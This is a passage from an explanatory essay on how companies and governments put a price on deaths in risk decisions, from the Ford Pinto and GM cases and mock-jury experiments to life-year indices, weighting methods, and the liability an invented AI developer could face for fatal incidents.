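In May 1972 a six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car ran into the back of it. The Pinto's fuel tank burst and the car caught fire. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned and disfigured. A jury awarded Grimshaw $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and deter others. The trial judge cut the $125 million to $3.5 million, and an appeal court upheld the lower figure in 1981.

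In 1973, Ford prepared a memo for the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, to oppose a proposed rule on fuel leaks. The memo is the source of the $11 repair figure in the popular story, in which Ford sold a car it knew would kill people because it had worked out that paying for burn deaths would be cheaper than the repair. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, gives the memo's totals as $137.5 million in costs, or $11 for each of 12.5 million vehicles, and $49.6 million in benefits. Ford's analysts valued each burn death at $200,000, and accounts of the memo usually put the number of deaths at 180.

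The legal scholar Gary Schwartz corrected the story in a 1991 article, *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*. The memo was about fires after rollovers, whereas the Pinto was notorious for fires after rear-end crashes. It covered vehicles from every manufacturer, and it compared the cost of the rule with the cost to society of deaths and injuries, not with Ford's legal bills. Ford wrote it the year after Gray died, too late to have influenced the Pinto's design. Viscusi traces the $200,000 to typical court awards for a death, but NHTSA had calculated such a value in 1972.

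None of this clears Ford. Tamura (1981), the appeal judgment in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co*, describes crash tests in which the fuel tank was punctured at only 21 miles per hour. For $15.30 per car, Ford could have made the tank safe in a crash like Grimshaw's at up to 34 to 38 miles per hour. A former Ford executive testified that senior managers knew of the danger and went ahead to save money. The judge also cited a report, discussed by managers in 1971, on how much Ford would save by postponing even minimal fixes. He wrote that Ford had been "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits". Viscusi says that lawyers also used the 1973 rollover memo in court, but Tamura relies on the 1971 report, which is much closer to the popular story because it concerned Ford's own savings.

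The Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group, says the jury wanted Ford to pay more than the $124 million it had earned from the Pinto. The size of the punitive award therefore seems unrelated to the figures in either document.

The price per death determined the 1973 memo's conclusion. If there were 180 deaths, preventing them accounted for $36 million of the $49.6 million in benefits, and the rule would have broken even at about $690,000 per death. The US transport department's 2012 value of $9.1 million per death is roughly $1.8 million in 1973 prices, which would have made the benefits more than twice the costs.

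### General Motors and Chrysler

General Motors (GM) had a similar memo. In 1973 an engineer, Edward Ivey, also valued a death at $200,000 and calculated that preventing all fuel fires would be worth about $2.20 per new car. He added that it was impossible to put a value on human life. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury that had heard about the memo awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages to six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them," one juror told Reuters. The plaintiffs had argued that GM could have prevented the fire by moving the fuel tank, for $8.59 per car.

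Viscusi recalculated the benefit of moving the tank with a VSL of $7 million and got $77 per car, far more than the $8.59 cost. The move would have been worthwhile if each death was valued at more than about $780,000. The jury therefore had a good reason to object to GM's number, although the juror quoted above seems to have objected to using numbers at all.

In 1997 a jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages against Chrysler after a six-year-old boy was thrown from a minivan and killed. Chrysler had decided against a stronger door latch that would have cost 50 cents per vehicle plus $100,000 for tools. Viscusi thinks jurors in such cases compare 50 cents with a dead child. The company had to choose before the crash, when it could only estimate how many deaths the latch would prevent across all its minivans. Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge, made the same point about a man injured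 on an escalator, who comes to court "as a person, not a probability".

These verdicts do not prove that the calculations caused the large awards. The juries also heard evidence that the designs were dangerous, and no one knows what they would have awarded if they had not seen the memos.

### Mock jurors

Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, made the comparison with an experiment on 489 people eligible for jury service. In the main versions, they read about a car maker that had not made a $40 million change to a vehicle's electrical system that would have prevented ten expected deaths, at $4 million per life saved. A court had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and the company had since fixed the design. Participants read standard jury instructions and decided whether to award punitive damages, and how much. Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, reports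 a second round with 206 people, whose results are in the bottom two rows of the table.

| What the company did | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No cost-benefit analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis at $800,000 per death | about the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis at $3 million per death, NHTSA's value at the time | no lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by an engineer, which the company did not use | 89% | $3 million |
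| Analysis, with an explanation of how such studies had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

The company that used the government's method and its higher price for a life faced a median award ten times that of the company with no analysis. The abstract of Viscusi's 2000 paper says that analysis also made people more likely to punish the company at all, but his 2015 summary reports no change in that likelihood. Both report larger awards against companies that did an analysis.

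Viscusi attributes the larger awards to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. If the company valued a death at $3 million, a juror who wanted to make it care more had to choose a higher figure. In *The Challenge of Punitive Damages Mathematics*, Viscusi found more evidence of anchoring. Many of the 353 people who had a formula for calculating punitive damages abandoned it after seeing the amount a lawyer had requested or the press had reported in a similar case.

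What the companies knew could better justify part of the difference. The company without an analysis thought there might be some risk but did not believe it was significant, while the companies with an analysis expected ten deaths and left the design alone. Punitive damages usually depend on what the defendant knew, and in Grimshaw's case the test was whether Ford had shown "conscious disregard" for others' safety. People who punished the better-informed companies more may have been applying that idea. This cannot explain why the award rose from $3.5 million to $10 million, because those two companies knew the same things and differed only in the price they put on a life. MacCoun says in a published reply, *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, that the results should surprise nobody after the Pinto controversy.

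The experiment also leaves out a benefit of putting a higher price on life. The design change cost $4 million per life, so a company that valued a life at $800,000 or $3 million would reject it, but one that used the current $14.2 million would make it and prevent the deaths. A higher price can therefore make a trial less likely, although it can also increase the award if there is one.

Real awards may also be smaller than the mock ones suggest. The mock awards came from participants filling in a survey alone, but a judge can cut a real jury's award, as happened to Grimshaw. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* found that state judges made fewer mistakes about risk than ordinary citizens and were less inclined to demand zero risk. The Supreme Court has also limited punitive damages. In 2003 it told a Californian court to reconsider a different award against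 Ford in light of those limits, and as a result the California Court of Appeal re-examined the Grimshaw decision in *Romo v. Ford Motor*.

### Should a company write the number down?

Suppose the safeguard against the cyberattack would cost the invented AI developer $16 million a year and break even at $10 million per death. The developer values a death at $6.6 million, the US health department's low figure, so it rejects the safeguard. Then the cyberattack happens and 60 people die. The families' lawyers could show a jury a document in which the developer estimated the chance of the attack at 1% a year, predicted 60 deaths, priced them and rejected the safeguard. Without that document, the lawyers would have to use emails and testimony to piece together what the managers knew.

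That gives the developer's lawyers a reason to discourage the analysis or keep it vague. But having no analysis is also risky, since 85% of Viscusi's participants wanted to punish the company that had none. Avoiding the subject can turn out badly, as it later did at GM. In 2014 GM began recalling millions of cars with a faulty ignition switch that could cut the power while the car was moving and disable the airbags. GM attributed 13 deaths to it. GM officials had classified the faulty switch as a customer convenience issue, and a confidential memo had told staff not to write words such as "defect", "problem", "safety", "deathtrap" and "Titanic".

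Viscusi found no sign of any economic study of safety in the 315-page investigation that GM commissioned. In 2007 GM estimated the cost of a recall at $100 million. At $9.1 million each, preventing the 13 deaths was worth $118 million, so even a crude analysis done with hindsight would have favoured the recall. By January 2015 the administrator of GM's compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims, which raises the value of preventing the deaths to $455 million. GM's careful wording did not keep its attitude private, because the memo on forbidden words became an exhibit to its settlement with NHTSA.

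Viscusi suspects that GM stopped analysing safety because juries had punished it for doing so, but accepts that nobody has established the link. GM's ban on certain words looks like advice from people worried about lawsuits. But a company could avoid inflammatory language and still count the expected deaths, and GM seems to have avoided the language without counting the deaths.

### Protecting the analysis

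One remedy is to explain the analysis better. In the version of Viscusi's experiment with the lowest share of punitive awards, participants learned that similar studies had led the company to strengthen its doors and add stability controls, and that it had chosen other design changes that might save more lives for less money. This turns a choice between money and lives into something closer to a choice between lives. The fuller explanation brought the median award back down to $1 million, the same as for a company with no analysis. A company can only use this defence honestly if it did spend money on better safety measures elsewhere, so the developer could not use it if it had kept the $16 million.

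Giving jurors better instructions seems less promising. In his 2002 article, Viscusi also tested model instructions meant to produce economically sensible awards, and found that mock jurors would not or could not follow them.

Viscusi therefore proposes a "safe harbour" that would legally protect companies if they followed the procedures federal agencies use for their own rules and adopted the transport department's VSL. If a safety feature failed the cost-benefit test, the company could use the analysis in its defence, but the plaintiffs could not introduce it themselves. If the feature passed and the company left it out, the analysis would not be protected. In a stronger version, companies would file their analyses with the transport department for approval.

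The worst fault of the Ford and GM memos was that they valued a death at a fraction of what people would pay to prevent one. Fixing the price would remove that fault, but a company could still adjust the other inputs. At $14.2 million per death, the developer's safeguard is worth $18.5 million a year and passes the test. If the developer put the chance of the cyberattack at 0.8% instead of 1%, the safeguard would be worth $14.8 million and would fail. The developer could then keep the families from showing the jury its analysis, including the 0.8% estimate that made the safeguard fail. Car makers and regulators can check such estimates against years of crash records, but nobody has a comparable record for attacks that use advanced AI.

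The official VSL may also be too low for defects. Agencies use it to price safety improvements, but a defect takes away safety that customers thought they already had, and Viscusi notes that people usually mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. A company could therefore follow the safe harbour's rules and still underprice the harm.

Another objection is that fines are often too small to replace the threat of a large jury award. In 1981 Tamura rejected Ford's complaint that its punitive damages far exceeded the federal maximum penalty of $800,000, on the grounds that such low penalties were why punitive damages were needed. The maximum had risen to $35 million by the time NHTSA fined GM, but that was still less than a third of the $118 million value of the 13 lives. Viscusi would raise the penalty for failing to report a defect to the full VSL for each expected death. If lawmakers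 protected companies' analyses without raising the fines, they would make it cheaper for companies to leave a danger in place.

Even with both changes, the proposal fits car makers better than AI developers. Viscusi's standard for a car is the level of safety that well-informed customers would choose, given that safer cars cost them more. Someone who dies in an epidemic that began with a developer's model may never have used the model, and so may never have received a cheaper or better product in return for the risk.

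## What can be shown instead of a single money curve?

A company worried about how a jury would react to a price per death may want to present its risks without one. Its analysts can plot deaths and dollars on separate curves, score both from 1 to 5, convert everything to years of life, or report only the price at which a decision would change. Some of these methods avoid a price, but others contain one that is harder to see.

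### Two curves side by side

Plotting a separate curve for each kind of loss avoids putting a money value on deaths or irreversible harm. In Steve Poppe's train-crash model for the FAIR Institute, the simulations of financial losses and deaths use the same crash frequency, and the number of deaths also affects the fines and court judgments. Poppe ran 1,000 trials and plotted each as a dot, with financial loss on one axis and deaths on the other.

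Financial losses and deaths rose together, though less closely in the worst trials. Poppe thought this was good news for the railway, because spending to cut financial losses would also tend to save lives. Much of the link came from the railway's payments of $500,000 to $5 million for each death, so Poppe concluded that making a company liable for deaths brings its financial interests closer to public safety.

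The railway can't tell from the correlation which measures would reduce both losses. Equipment that automatically slows a speeding train could prevent the crash, whereas better lawyers would reduce the payments without saving anyone. To compare the measures, the analyst would have to rerun both simulations with each one in place.

For the invented AI developer, 1,000 trials of one year each would be too few, because there is a 37% chance that none would contain an epidemic. The plot would then omit the event that causes nearly all the average loss. A table is also clearer than a plot when there are only three scenarios.

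| What happens in the year | Chance | Deaths | Economic damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Outage only | 9.9% | 0 | $0.2 billion |
| Cyberattack only | 0.9% | 60 | $1 billion |
| Outage and cyberattack | 0.1% | 60 | $1.2 billion |
| Epidemic, with or without the others | 0.1% | at least 100,000 | at least $500 billion |

The table shows which deaths occur with which damage, information that two finished curves leave out. Readers who want a single money curve can draw one from the table using their own price per death.

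Separate curves are most useful when similar damage can come with very different death tolls. In 1989 an earthquake in Newcastle, Australia, killed 13 people and injured 160. *The Global Role of Earthquake Fatalities in Decision-Making* (Daniell, Schaefer and colleagues, 2017) uses lost earnings to value these deaths and injuries at about 50 million Australian dollars, around 5% of the total loss. It adds that 200 to 300 people could have died if a workers' club had been full at the time. At the same rate per death, the loss from those deaths would have been roughly 0.8 to 1.2 billion dollars, about as much as all the other damage. The two versions of the earthquake would appear at almost the same point on a damage curve but far apart on an F-N curve.

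Daniell and colleagues draw F-N curves for countries in Eastern Europe and Central Asia so that governments can compare earthquakes with other disasters and with steadier causes of death. Averages can mislead in these comparisons. In an average year, earthquakes kill more people than traffic in very few countries, but around 50 countries have had at least one year in which earthquakes killed more.

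If a safeguard improves both curves, the decision maker can approve it without putting a price on a death. But eliminating the outage improves the developer's damage curve more, on average, while eliminating the cyberattack improves its F-N curve more. Showing two curves avoids pricing a death here only because it leaves open which of the two to eliminate.

### Matching scales of severity

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* scores harm from 0 to 5 in seven areas, including human welfare, essential services, the economy and the environment. Officials score the worst plausible version of each event. The register gives the bands below for deaths and economic cost. The right-hand column shows the lowest cost in each row divided by the lowest number of deaths.

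| Score | Deaths | Economic cost | Implied price per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | millions of pounds | £1 million |
| 2 | 9–40 | tens of millions | £1.1 million |
| 3 | 41–200 | hundreds of millions | £2.4 million |
| 4 | 201–1,000 | billions | £5 million |
| 5 | more than 1,000 | tens of billions | £10 million |

The implied exchange rate rises tenfold from the top row to the bottom because each step multiplies the money by ten but the deaths by only about five. Officials probably chose the bands for convenience and did not mean to value deaths more highly in larger disasters.

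Combining the scores can produce much stranger prices. In an earlier edition of the register, the UK government took the mean of five scores, for deaths, illness or injury, social disruption, economic harm and psychological impact, so a one-point rise in any score counted the same. If officials averaged scores based on the current bands, an increase from 1 death to 9 would count the same as an increase in economic cost from £1 billion to £10 billion, which implies £1.1 billion per death. An increase from 201 deaths to 1,001 would count the same as an increase from £1 million to £10 million, which implies about £11,000 per death.

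The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes overall impact as driven by the most severe consequences. If that means overall impact equals the highest score for any one kind of harm, officials no longer weigh one kind of harm against another, but the lesser harms do not affect the result.

The next table applies the British scales to the developer's scenarios. The register measures likelihood over two years for deliberate attacks and five years for other events, so the epidemic's likelihood score depends on whether someone starts it deliberately.

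| Scenario | Likelihood score | Deaths score | Economic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Cyberattack | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Epidemic | 1 if deliberate, 2 if accidental | 5 | 5 |

The cyberattack does five times as much damage as the outage, but both get an economic score of 3. If the highest score determines overall impact, the two events are rated the same, although one kills 60 people and the other kills nobody. The epidemic would get the same scores if it killed 1,001 people instead of 100,000.

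Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the latest register gives cyberattacks on data centres, water companies and police systems the same likelihood, 5–25%, and the same "moderate" impact. That impact rating covers up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds, so it can't show which attack would be deadliest.

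Scales let officials include harms that are very hard to count. The UK government (2024) lists "public outrage" among the harms it scores, in an internal guide that the UK Covid-19 inquiry released. Scores like these may be enough for deciding which emergencies need a plan, but they are not enough for calculating an average loss or deciding how much to spend, because they don't show how large a loss is within its band.

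### Counting in years of life

The economist Ilan Noy proposed measuring disasters in years of life instead of money. Noy's premise, as set out on VoxEU, is that a human life has the same value everywhere but a dollar of damage does not, because losing a dollar hurts a poor country more than a rich one. Wilson and Noy (2022), in *Fifty Years of Peril*, use this formula:

life-years lost = M × (92 − a) + N × e × T + (1 − c) × Y ÷ P.

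M is the number of deaths and a is the median age in the country. The 92 is a long life expectancy from the World Health Organization's method for measuring disease. N is the number of people injured, e is the share of wellbeing they lose (0.054) and T is how long they take to recover (three years). Each injured person therefore loses about two months of life. Y is the economic damage, P is yearly income per head and c is the share of people's time not spent working, which Noy sets at 0.75.

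The last term contains the exchange rate. Dividing the damage by income per head gives the number of years of work that would pay for it. Noy counts only a quarter of each year as lost, because people spend about a quarter of their time working. One life-year is therefore equivalent to damage worth four years of income per head.

Suppose all the developer's losses fall on a country with an income of $80,000 per person and a median age of 40. Each life-year is then equivalent to $320,000 of damage, and each death counts as 52 life-years, or about $16.6 million.

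| Scenario | Life-years lost through deaths | Life-years lost through damage | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | 0 | 625 | 62.50 |
| Cyberattack | 3,120 | 3,125 | 62.45 |
| Epidemic | 5.2 million | 1.6 million | about 6,760 |

The outage and the cyberattack almost tie because the formula counts a death as $16.6 million, which is close to the price at which the developer's choice switches. If the formula used a life expectancy of 80 instead of 92, a death would count as $12.8 million and the outage would be clearly worse. If people spent a fifth of their time working instead of a quarter, a death would count as $20.8 million and the cyberattack would be worse. The assumptions about lifespans and working hours have the same effect as a dollar price per death, even though the developer doesn't see one.

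People can also disagree about whether work should count as lost life at all. A builder who spends a year repairing flooded houses has lost some leisure and could have built something else, but has still lived through the year. Anyone who thinks that year of repairs is much less bad than losing a quarter of a year to death should give damage less weight, which would raise the price per death.

The index is better suited to comparing countries. Damage of $1 billion counts as 3,125 life-years in the rich country above but 250,000 in a country with an income of $1,000 per head. *Comparing the direct human impact of natural disasters* (Noy, 2015) calculates that in 2011 New Zealand lost 180,000 life-years to the Christchurch earthquakes and Thailand lost 2.6 million to the floods around Bangkok. Both losses come to about 15 days per inhabitant.

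Within a poor country, the implied price of a death is still low, at $288,000 if income is $1,000 per head and the median age is 20. But a death there counts for more than a death in a rich country, because the victims are younger. Adding up national values of a statistical life (VSLs) would instead give it less weight.

Some of the index's findings hold at almost any exchange rate. Wilson and Noy found that natural disasters caused the loss of 456 million life-years between 1970 and 2019, compared with 19 million for terrorism. Even when they set the values of e, T and c for terrorism to their theoretical extremes, its toll was only 8% of that of natural disasters. Other findings depend more on the exchange rate. Doan and Noy, writing for UNDRR, the UN's office for disaster risk, found that economic losses made up most of the total loss from Covid-19 in 2020. Giving work less weight would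 shrink those economic losses and leave the deaths unchanged.

Planners may still want a dollar figure. *A life-year approach for measuring the human cost of disaster displacement* (Housset, Noy and colleagues, 2026) calculates the life-years lost when a disaster forces people from their homes, then converts them to dollars for use in budgets. It suggests $100,000 to $300,000 per life-year in rich countries and $1,000 to $10,000 in the poorest. If a flood displaces a million people for six days and the disruption lasts four times as long, the loss by the paper's formula is about 2,760 life-years. That is $552 million at $200,000 per life-year but $13.8 million at $5,000. Converting to dollars brings back the gap between rich and poor that Noy designed the life-year index to remove.

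### Weights in place of prices

Multi-attribute utility scores each outcome on several scales and combines the scores with explicit weights. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the method in a 1976 book. An earlier survey, Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, describes how planners used it to choose sites for airports and power plants. With two scales, the simplest version is

U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂,

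where u₁ is the score for deaths and u₂ the score for damage. Each runs from 0 for the worst outcome under consideration to 1 for the best, and the weights k₁ and k₂ add up to 1.

Swing weighting is one way to find the weights. Suppose the developer's scales run from 100 deaths to none and from $1 billion of damage to none. The analyst asks the managers to imagine the worst outcome on both scales and say which one they would rather improve to the best. If they choose eliminating the deaths, the analyst gives that improvement 100 points and asks how many points eliminating the damage is worth. If they say 50, the weights are 100 ÷ 150 for deaths and 50 ÷ 150 for damage, or about 0.67 and 0.33.

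The managers have now priced a death, perhaps without realising it. If the scores change in proportion to deaths and damage, the price is

(k₁ ÷ k₂) × (range of damage ÷ range of deaths) = 2 × ($1 billion ÷ 100) = $20 million.

At that price, they would eliminate the cyberattack. If they had given the damage 70 points instead of 50, the price would have been $14.3 million per death and they would have eliminated the outage instead. The choice switches at 60 points. Someone who refuses to choose between $14 million and $20 million per death probably can't reliably tell 50 points from 70.

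The weights are valid only for the ranges they were set for. To include the epidemic, the analyst would have to extend the scales to 100,000 deaths and $500 billion. If the managers kept the same weights, the price per death would halve to $10 million. Swing weighting should prevent this, because the managers compare the whole improvement on each scale, but only if they repeat the comparison for the new ranges.

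The simple formula also assumes that people don't care whether harms occur together. Imagine a coin toss between 100 deaths with $1 billion of damage and no harm at all. In another coin toss, one side brings 100 deaths and no damage, and the other brings $1 billion of damage and no deaths. The formula scores the two tosses equally, but someone who especially fears a double disaster would prefer the second toss. A more general formula, given in the lecture notes *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, allows for this:

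U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂.

The weights no longer have to add up to 1. If k₁ is 0.8 and k₂ is 0.5, one more death is equivalent to $25 million when there are no other losses, but to $16 million when there are already 100 deaths and $1 billion of damage. Each combination of deaths and damage still has a price per death, but an analyst can't use a single price to convert a whole F-N curve into money.

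*Evaluating Alternatives Involving Potential Fatalities*, a paper in *Operations Research*, divides the harm from deaths into the direct personal impact and the indirect impact on society. The developer could then judge the loss of 100,000 people separately from the effect of their deaths on everyone else. The method is useful because it makes managers examine such judgements one at a time, but it takes them a lot of effort, and they still have to put a money value on a death.

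### Finding the price at which the choice changes

A decision maker often needs to know only whether a death is worth more or less than some figure. If one safeguard prevents five more expected deaths than another and costs $100 million more, it is the better choice if a death is worth more than $20 million. In general, the price at which two options tie is

v* = (C₂ − C₁) ÷ (n₂ − n₁),

where n is the number of deaths each option prevents and C is its net cost, meaning its cost minus the damage it prevents.

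The developer might have three safeguards available but be able to adopt only one. The right-hand columns show each safeguard's net benefit, in millions of dollars, at the US health department's low, central and high values for 2026. The central value is rounded to $14.2 million, the transport department's figure.

| Safeguard | Net cost | Expected deaths prevented | At $6.6 million per death | At $14.2 million | At $21.5 million |
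|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Basic screening of users | $20 million | 4 | 6.4 | 36.8 | 66.0 |
| Outside audit | $80 million | 5 | −47.0 | −9.0 | 27.5 |
| Strict screening of users | $120 million | 9 | −60.6 | 7.8 | 73.5 |

Managers who agree that a death is worth between $6.6 million and $14.2 million can choose basic screening without narrowing that range. They only have to check its two ends. The difference in net benefit between two safeguards changes linearly with the value placed on a death, so a safeguard that is better at both ends is better everywhere in between.

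Over the full range up to $21.5 million, the choice depends on whether a death is valued at more than $20 million. The managers can still rule out doing nothing and the outside audit, because neither is best at any price in the range. They could show this on a graph with the price per death on the horizontal axis and a straight line for each safeguard's net benefit.

Results in this form can stay useful after the official price of a life changes. Of the 35 studies of health, safety and environmental programmes that Graham and Vaupel (1981) examined, 24 put a dollar value on lives, and 15 of those used lost earnings, a method US agencies have since abandoned. The other 11 studies reported only the cost per life saved, which a reader can adjust for inflation and compare with any price. But a textbook chapter, *Valuing Life*, points out that such figures can at most rule out the bad projects,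 and that someone still has to judge how much to spend.

Ranking projects by cost per life can also mislead when safety measures save money overall. Suppose two measures each save a shipping company $10 million overall, but one prevents one death and the other prevents five. Their net costs per death prevented are −$10 million and −$2 million, so a company that picked the lowest figure would choose the measure that prevents fewer deaths. For such cases, Spouge and Skjong's 2015 report for the European Maritime Safety Agency, *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability*, recommends comparing the measures' total net value.

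### Putting lives first

Strict priority avoids putting a price on deaths. The decision maker chooses the option with the fewest expected deaths and considers money only to break a tie. The developer would deal with the epidemic first, then the cyberattack and finally the outage.

Strict priority is a problem because almost every safety measure has some tiny effect on the chance of death. Suppose the developer has already made the cyberattack very unlikely, and another $1 billion would cut its yearly chance by one in a million. That would prevent 0.00006 expected deaths a year, at a cost of about $17 trillion per death. Under strict priority, the developer would have to spend the $1 billion on this before spending anything on the outage. A tiny error in an estimate could also decide the ranking, since a project that prevents 0.6001 expected deaths ranks above one that prevents 0.6, whatever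 they cost.

The developer could ignore any risk below, say, one in a million, but it would have to apply that cut-off to the combined probability of all the ways of causing the same harm. Otherwise, it could exclude a serious risk by dividing it into small enough parts. For example, a thousand separate ways of causing an epidemic, each just below the cut-off, would together be about as likely as the epidemic in scenario C.

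A more practical rule is to set a limit on the risk of deaths and compare money losses only once the risk is below it. Suppose the limit is a 0.5% yearly chance of 50 or more deaths. The developer's chance is 1.1%, and eliminating the cyberattack would bring it down to 0.1%. The developer therefore has to deal with the cyberattack before the outage, even though the outage causes the larger average loss when each death is valued at $14.2 million.

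This rule works badly near the limit. Under it, cutting the chance of the epidemic from 0.51% to 0.49% is worth any sum, but once the chance is below 0.5%, the developer can count only the economic damage that a further safeguard prevents. If that safeguard halved the chance, the 50 deaths it prevented in an average year would not count. Choosing the limit is also partly a decision about money, because a stricter limit costs more to meet.

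Regulators of passenger ships set limits on an F-N curve and also compare the cost of safety measures with a value of $3 million per death prevented. Spouge and Skjong calculated that this value should rise to about $7 million, and suggested testing decisions with values from $4 million to $8 million. They also suggested treating the F-N limits as guidelines that encourage companies to reduce the risk of catastrophes, rather than as rigid rules.

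If the developer did the same with a price of $14.2 million per death, it would still have to deal with the cyberattack first to meet its limit. But the safeguard that halved the chance of the epidemic would be worth $710 million a year, counting only the lives saved.

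## What does a death cost the company itself?

A stranger's death costs a company money only if somebody makes the company pay for it or stops doing business with it. An own-loss curve therefore counts the likely cost of lawsuits, fines and lost customers instead of the value of a statistical life (VSL). That cost can be lower or higher than the VSL, and in a large enough disaster it is zero for each additional death.

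### Losses from other people's reactions

FAIR, the method Poppe used for the train crash, divides a company's loss into primary and secondary loss. Primary loss comes from the event itself and the company's response to it, such as replacing a damaged server. Secondary loss comes from the reactions of outsiders, such as customers who leave, victims who sue and regulators who impose fines. The FAIR Institute lists six forms of loss, which do not include harm to other people. They are lost productivity, the cost of responding, the cost of replacing assets, lost competitive advantage, fines and judgments, and damage to reputation.

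Secondary losses also fall on the company itself. The FAIR Institute's *Primary vs. Secondary Loss in FAIR™ Analysis* explains that a fine is secondary, even though it directly hits the company's finances, because an outsider imposes it. When a train crash kills a passenger, the wrecked carriage is a primary loss to the railway. The death adds to the railway's losses only through what the family, the regulator and other passengers do in response.

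Outsiders do not always react, so secondary loss has its own probability. The FAIR Institute's *Second Thoughts on Secondary Loss in FAIR. What Are Your Thoughts?* gives the example of ransomware, where every attack interrupts work but only some lead to lawsuits. A death costs the company q × a on average, where q is the chance that the company has to pay and a is the payment. If families win $10 million half the time, that average is $5 million.

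That average can mislead when one event kills many people, because the families' claims tend to succeed or fail together. A court that finds an AI developer not responsible for a cyberattack will probably reject the claims of all 60 families. The curve should then show an even chance of paying $600 million or nothing, not a certain payment of $300 million.

### What companies have paid

Payments for deaths are often well below the VSL. The US government's fund for victims of the September 11 attacks had paid an average of about $2.1 million per death by the time it closed in 2004. That is roughly $3.6 million in 2025 prices, a quarter of the transport department's VSL of $14.2 million. General Motors' fund for victims of its faulty ignition switch, which opened in 2014, offered $1 million per death, plus lost earnings and $300,000 for a spouse and for each dependant.

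The gap exists partly because most American states base wrongful-death damages on what the survivors lost, such as income and companionship, and mostly leave out what staying alive was worth to the victim.

The cost can vary widely, as it did for Boeing after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In a January 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing set aside $500 million for the victims' families, or about $1.4 million per death, on top of private settlements that are mostly confidential. In November 2025 a federal jury in Chicago awarded $28.45 million, twice the VSL, to the family of one victim, Shikha Garg.

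In January 2020 Boeing estimated that regulators' grounding of the aircraft would cost it more than $18 billion, mostly in compensation for airlines and higher production costs. That is over $50 million for each of the 346 deaths. Valued at $14.2 million each, the deaths come to $4.9 billion. An analyst who counted only payments to families would have missed most of Boeing's loss. But the grounding cost so much because Boeing had hundreds of aircraft to fix and airlines waiting for them, so another company could not apply the $50 million figure to its own deaths.

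### Lawsuits over deaths linked to AI

Lawsuits against AI companies so far give little guidance on how much a death costs the company. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose app lets people chat with invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families also sued. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports that the company agreed early in 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's. The settlement amounts are not public.

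OpenAI faces many more suits. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 coordinated cases, not all of which concern deaths. Nine states have also sued the company, eight of them in October 2026. Those eight mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Any penalties in those cases would add to OpenAI's secondary loss but would not put a price on a death.

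A developer's liability may depend on who died and how. Most of the death suits concern people who used the chatbot themselves. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, for example, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the medication that was keeping her alive. Another suit concerns a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI replied that it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If courts accept that argument, a developer might owe little when a criminal uses its model to start a cyberattack or an epidemic.

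### Character.AI's bankruptcy

A plaintiff who wins a lawsuit collects little if the company has no money. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, three years after investors had valued it at $1 billion. The company said that legal costs contributed but that the business was unsustainable even without them, according to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month by August.

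The winning bid for the platform at a December auction was just over $32 million. Of this, $24.7 million was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), reports that Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. Both sales still needed court approval, and a hearing was due on 7 and 8 December.

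The two bids total about $52 million, enough to pay for ten deaths at $5 million each if the company owed nobody else. But Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that it had more than $50 million of debt. The company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). This generally means that people with claims against the old company must collect from the sale proceeds or insurance and cannot pursue the buyer.

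At its 2023 valuation, Character.AI would have seemed able to pay for 200 deaths at $5 million each. Most of that value was based on expected growth, and it was gone before any court could award it to a family. Analysts should therefore be careful about using a start-up's valuation to estimate what it could pay.

### The developer's own-loss curve

Suppose that the invented AI developer has assets of $50 billion, has to pay $5 million for each death and is fully liable for all economic damage. Its loss from an event is then

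own loss = min(D + $5 million × n, $50 billion),

where D is the economic damage, n is the number of deaths and "min" means the smaller of the two amounts.

| Scenario | Claims | Developer's own loss | Own loss, yearly average | Societal loss, yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: outage | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion | $20 million | $20 million |
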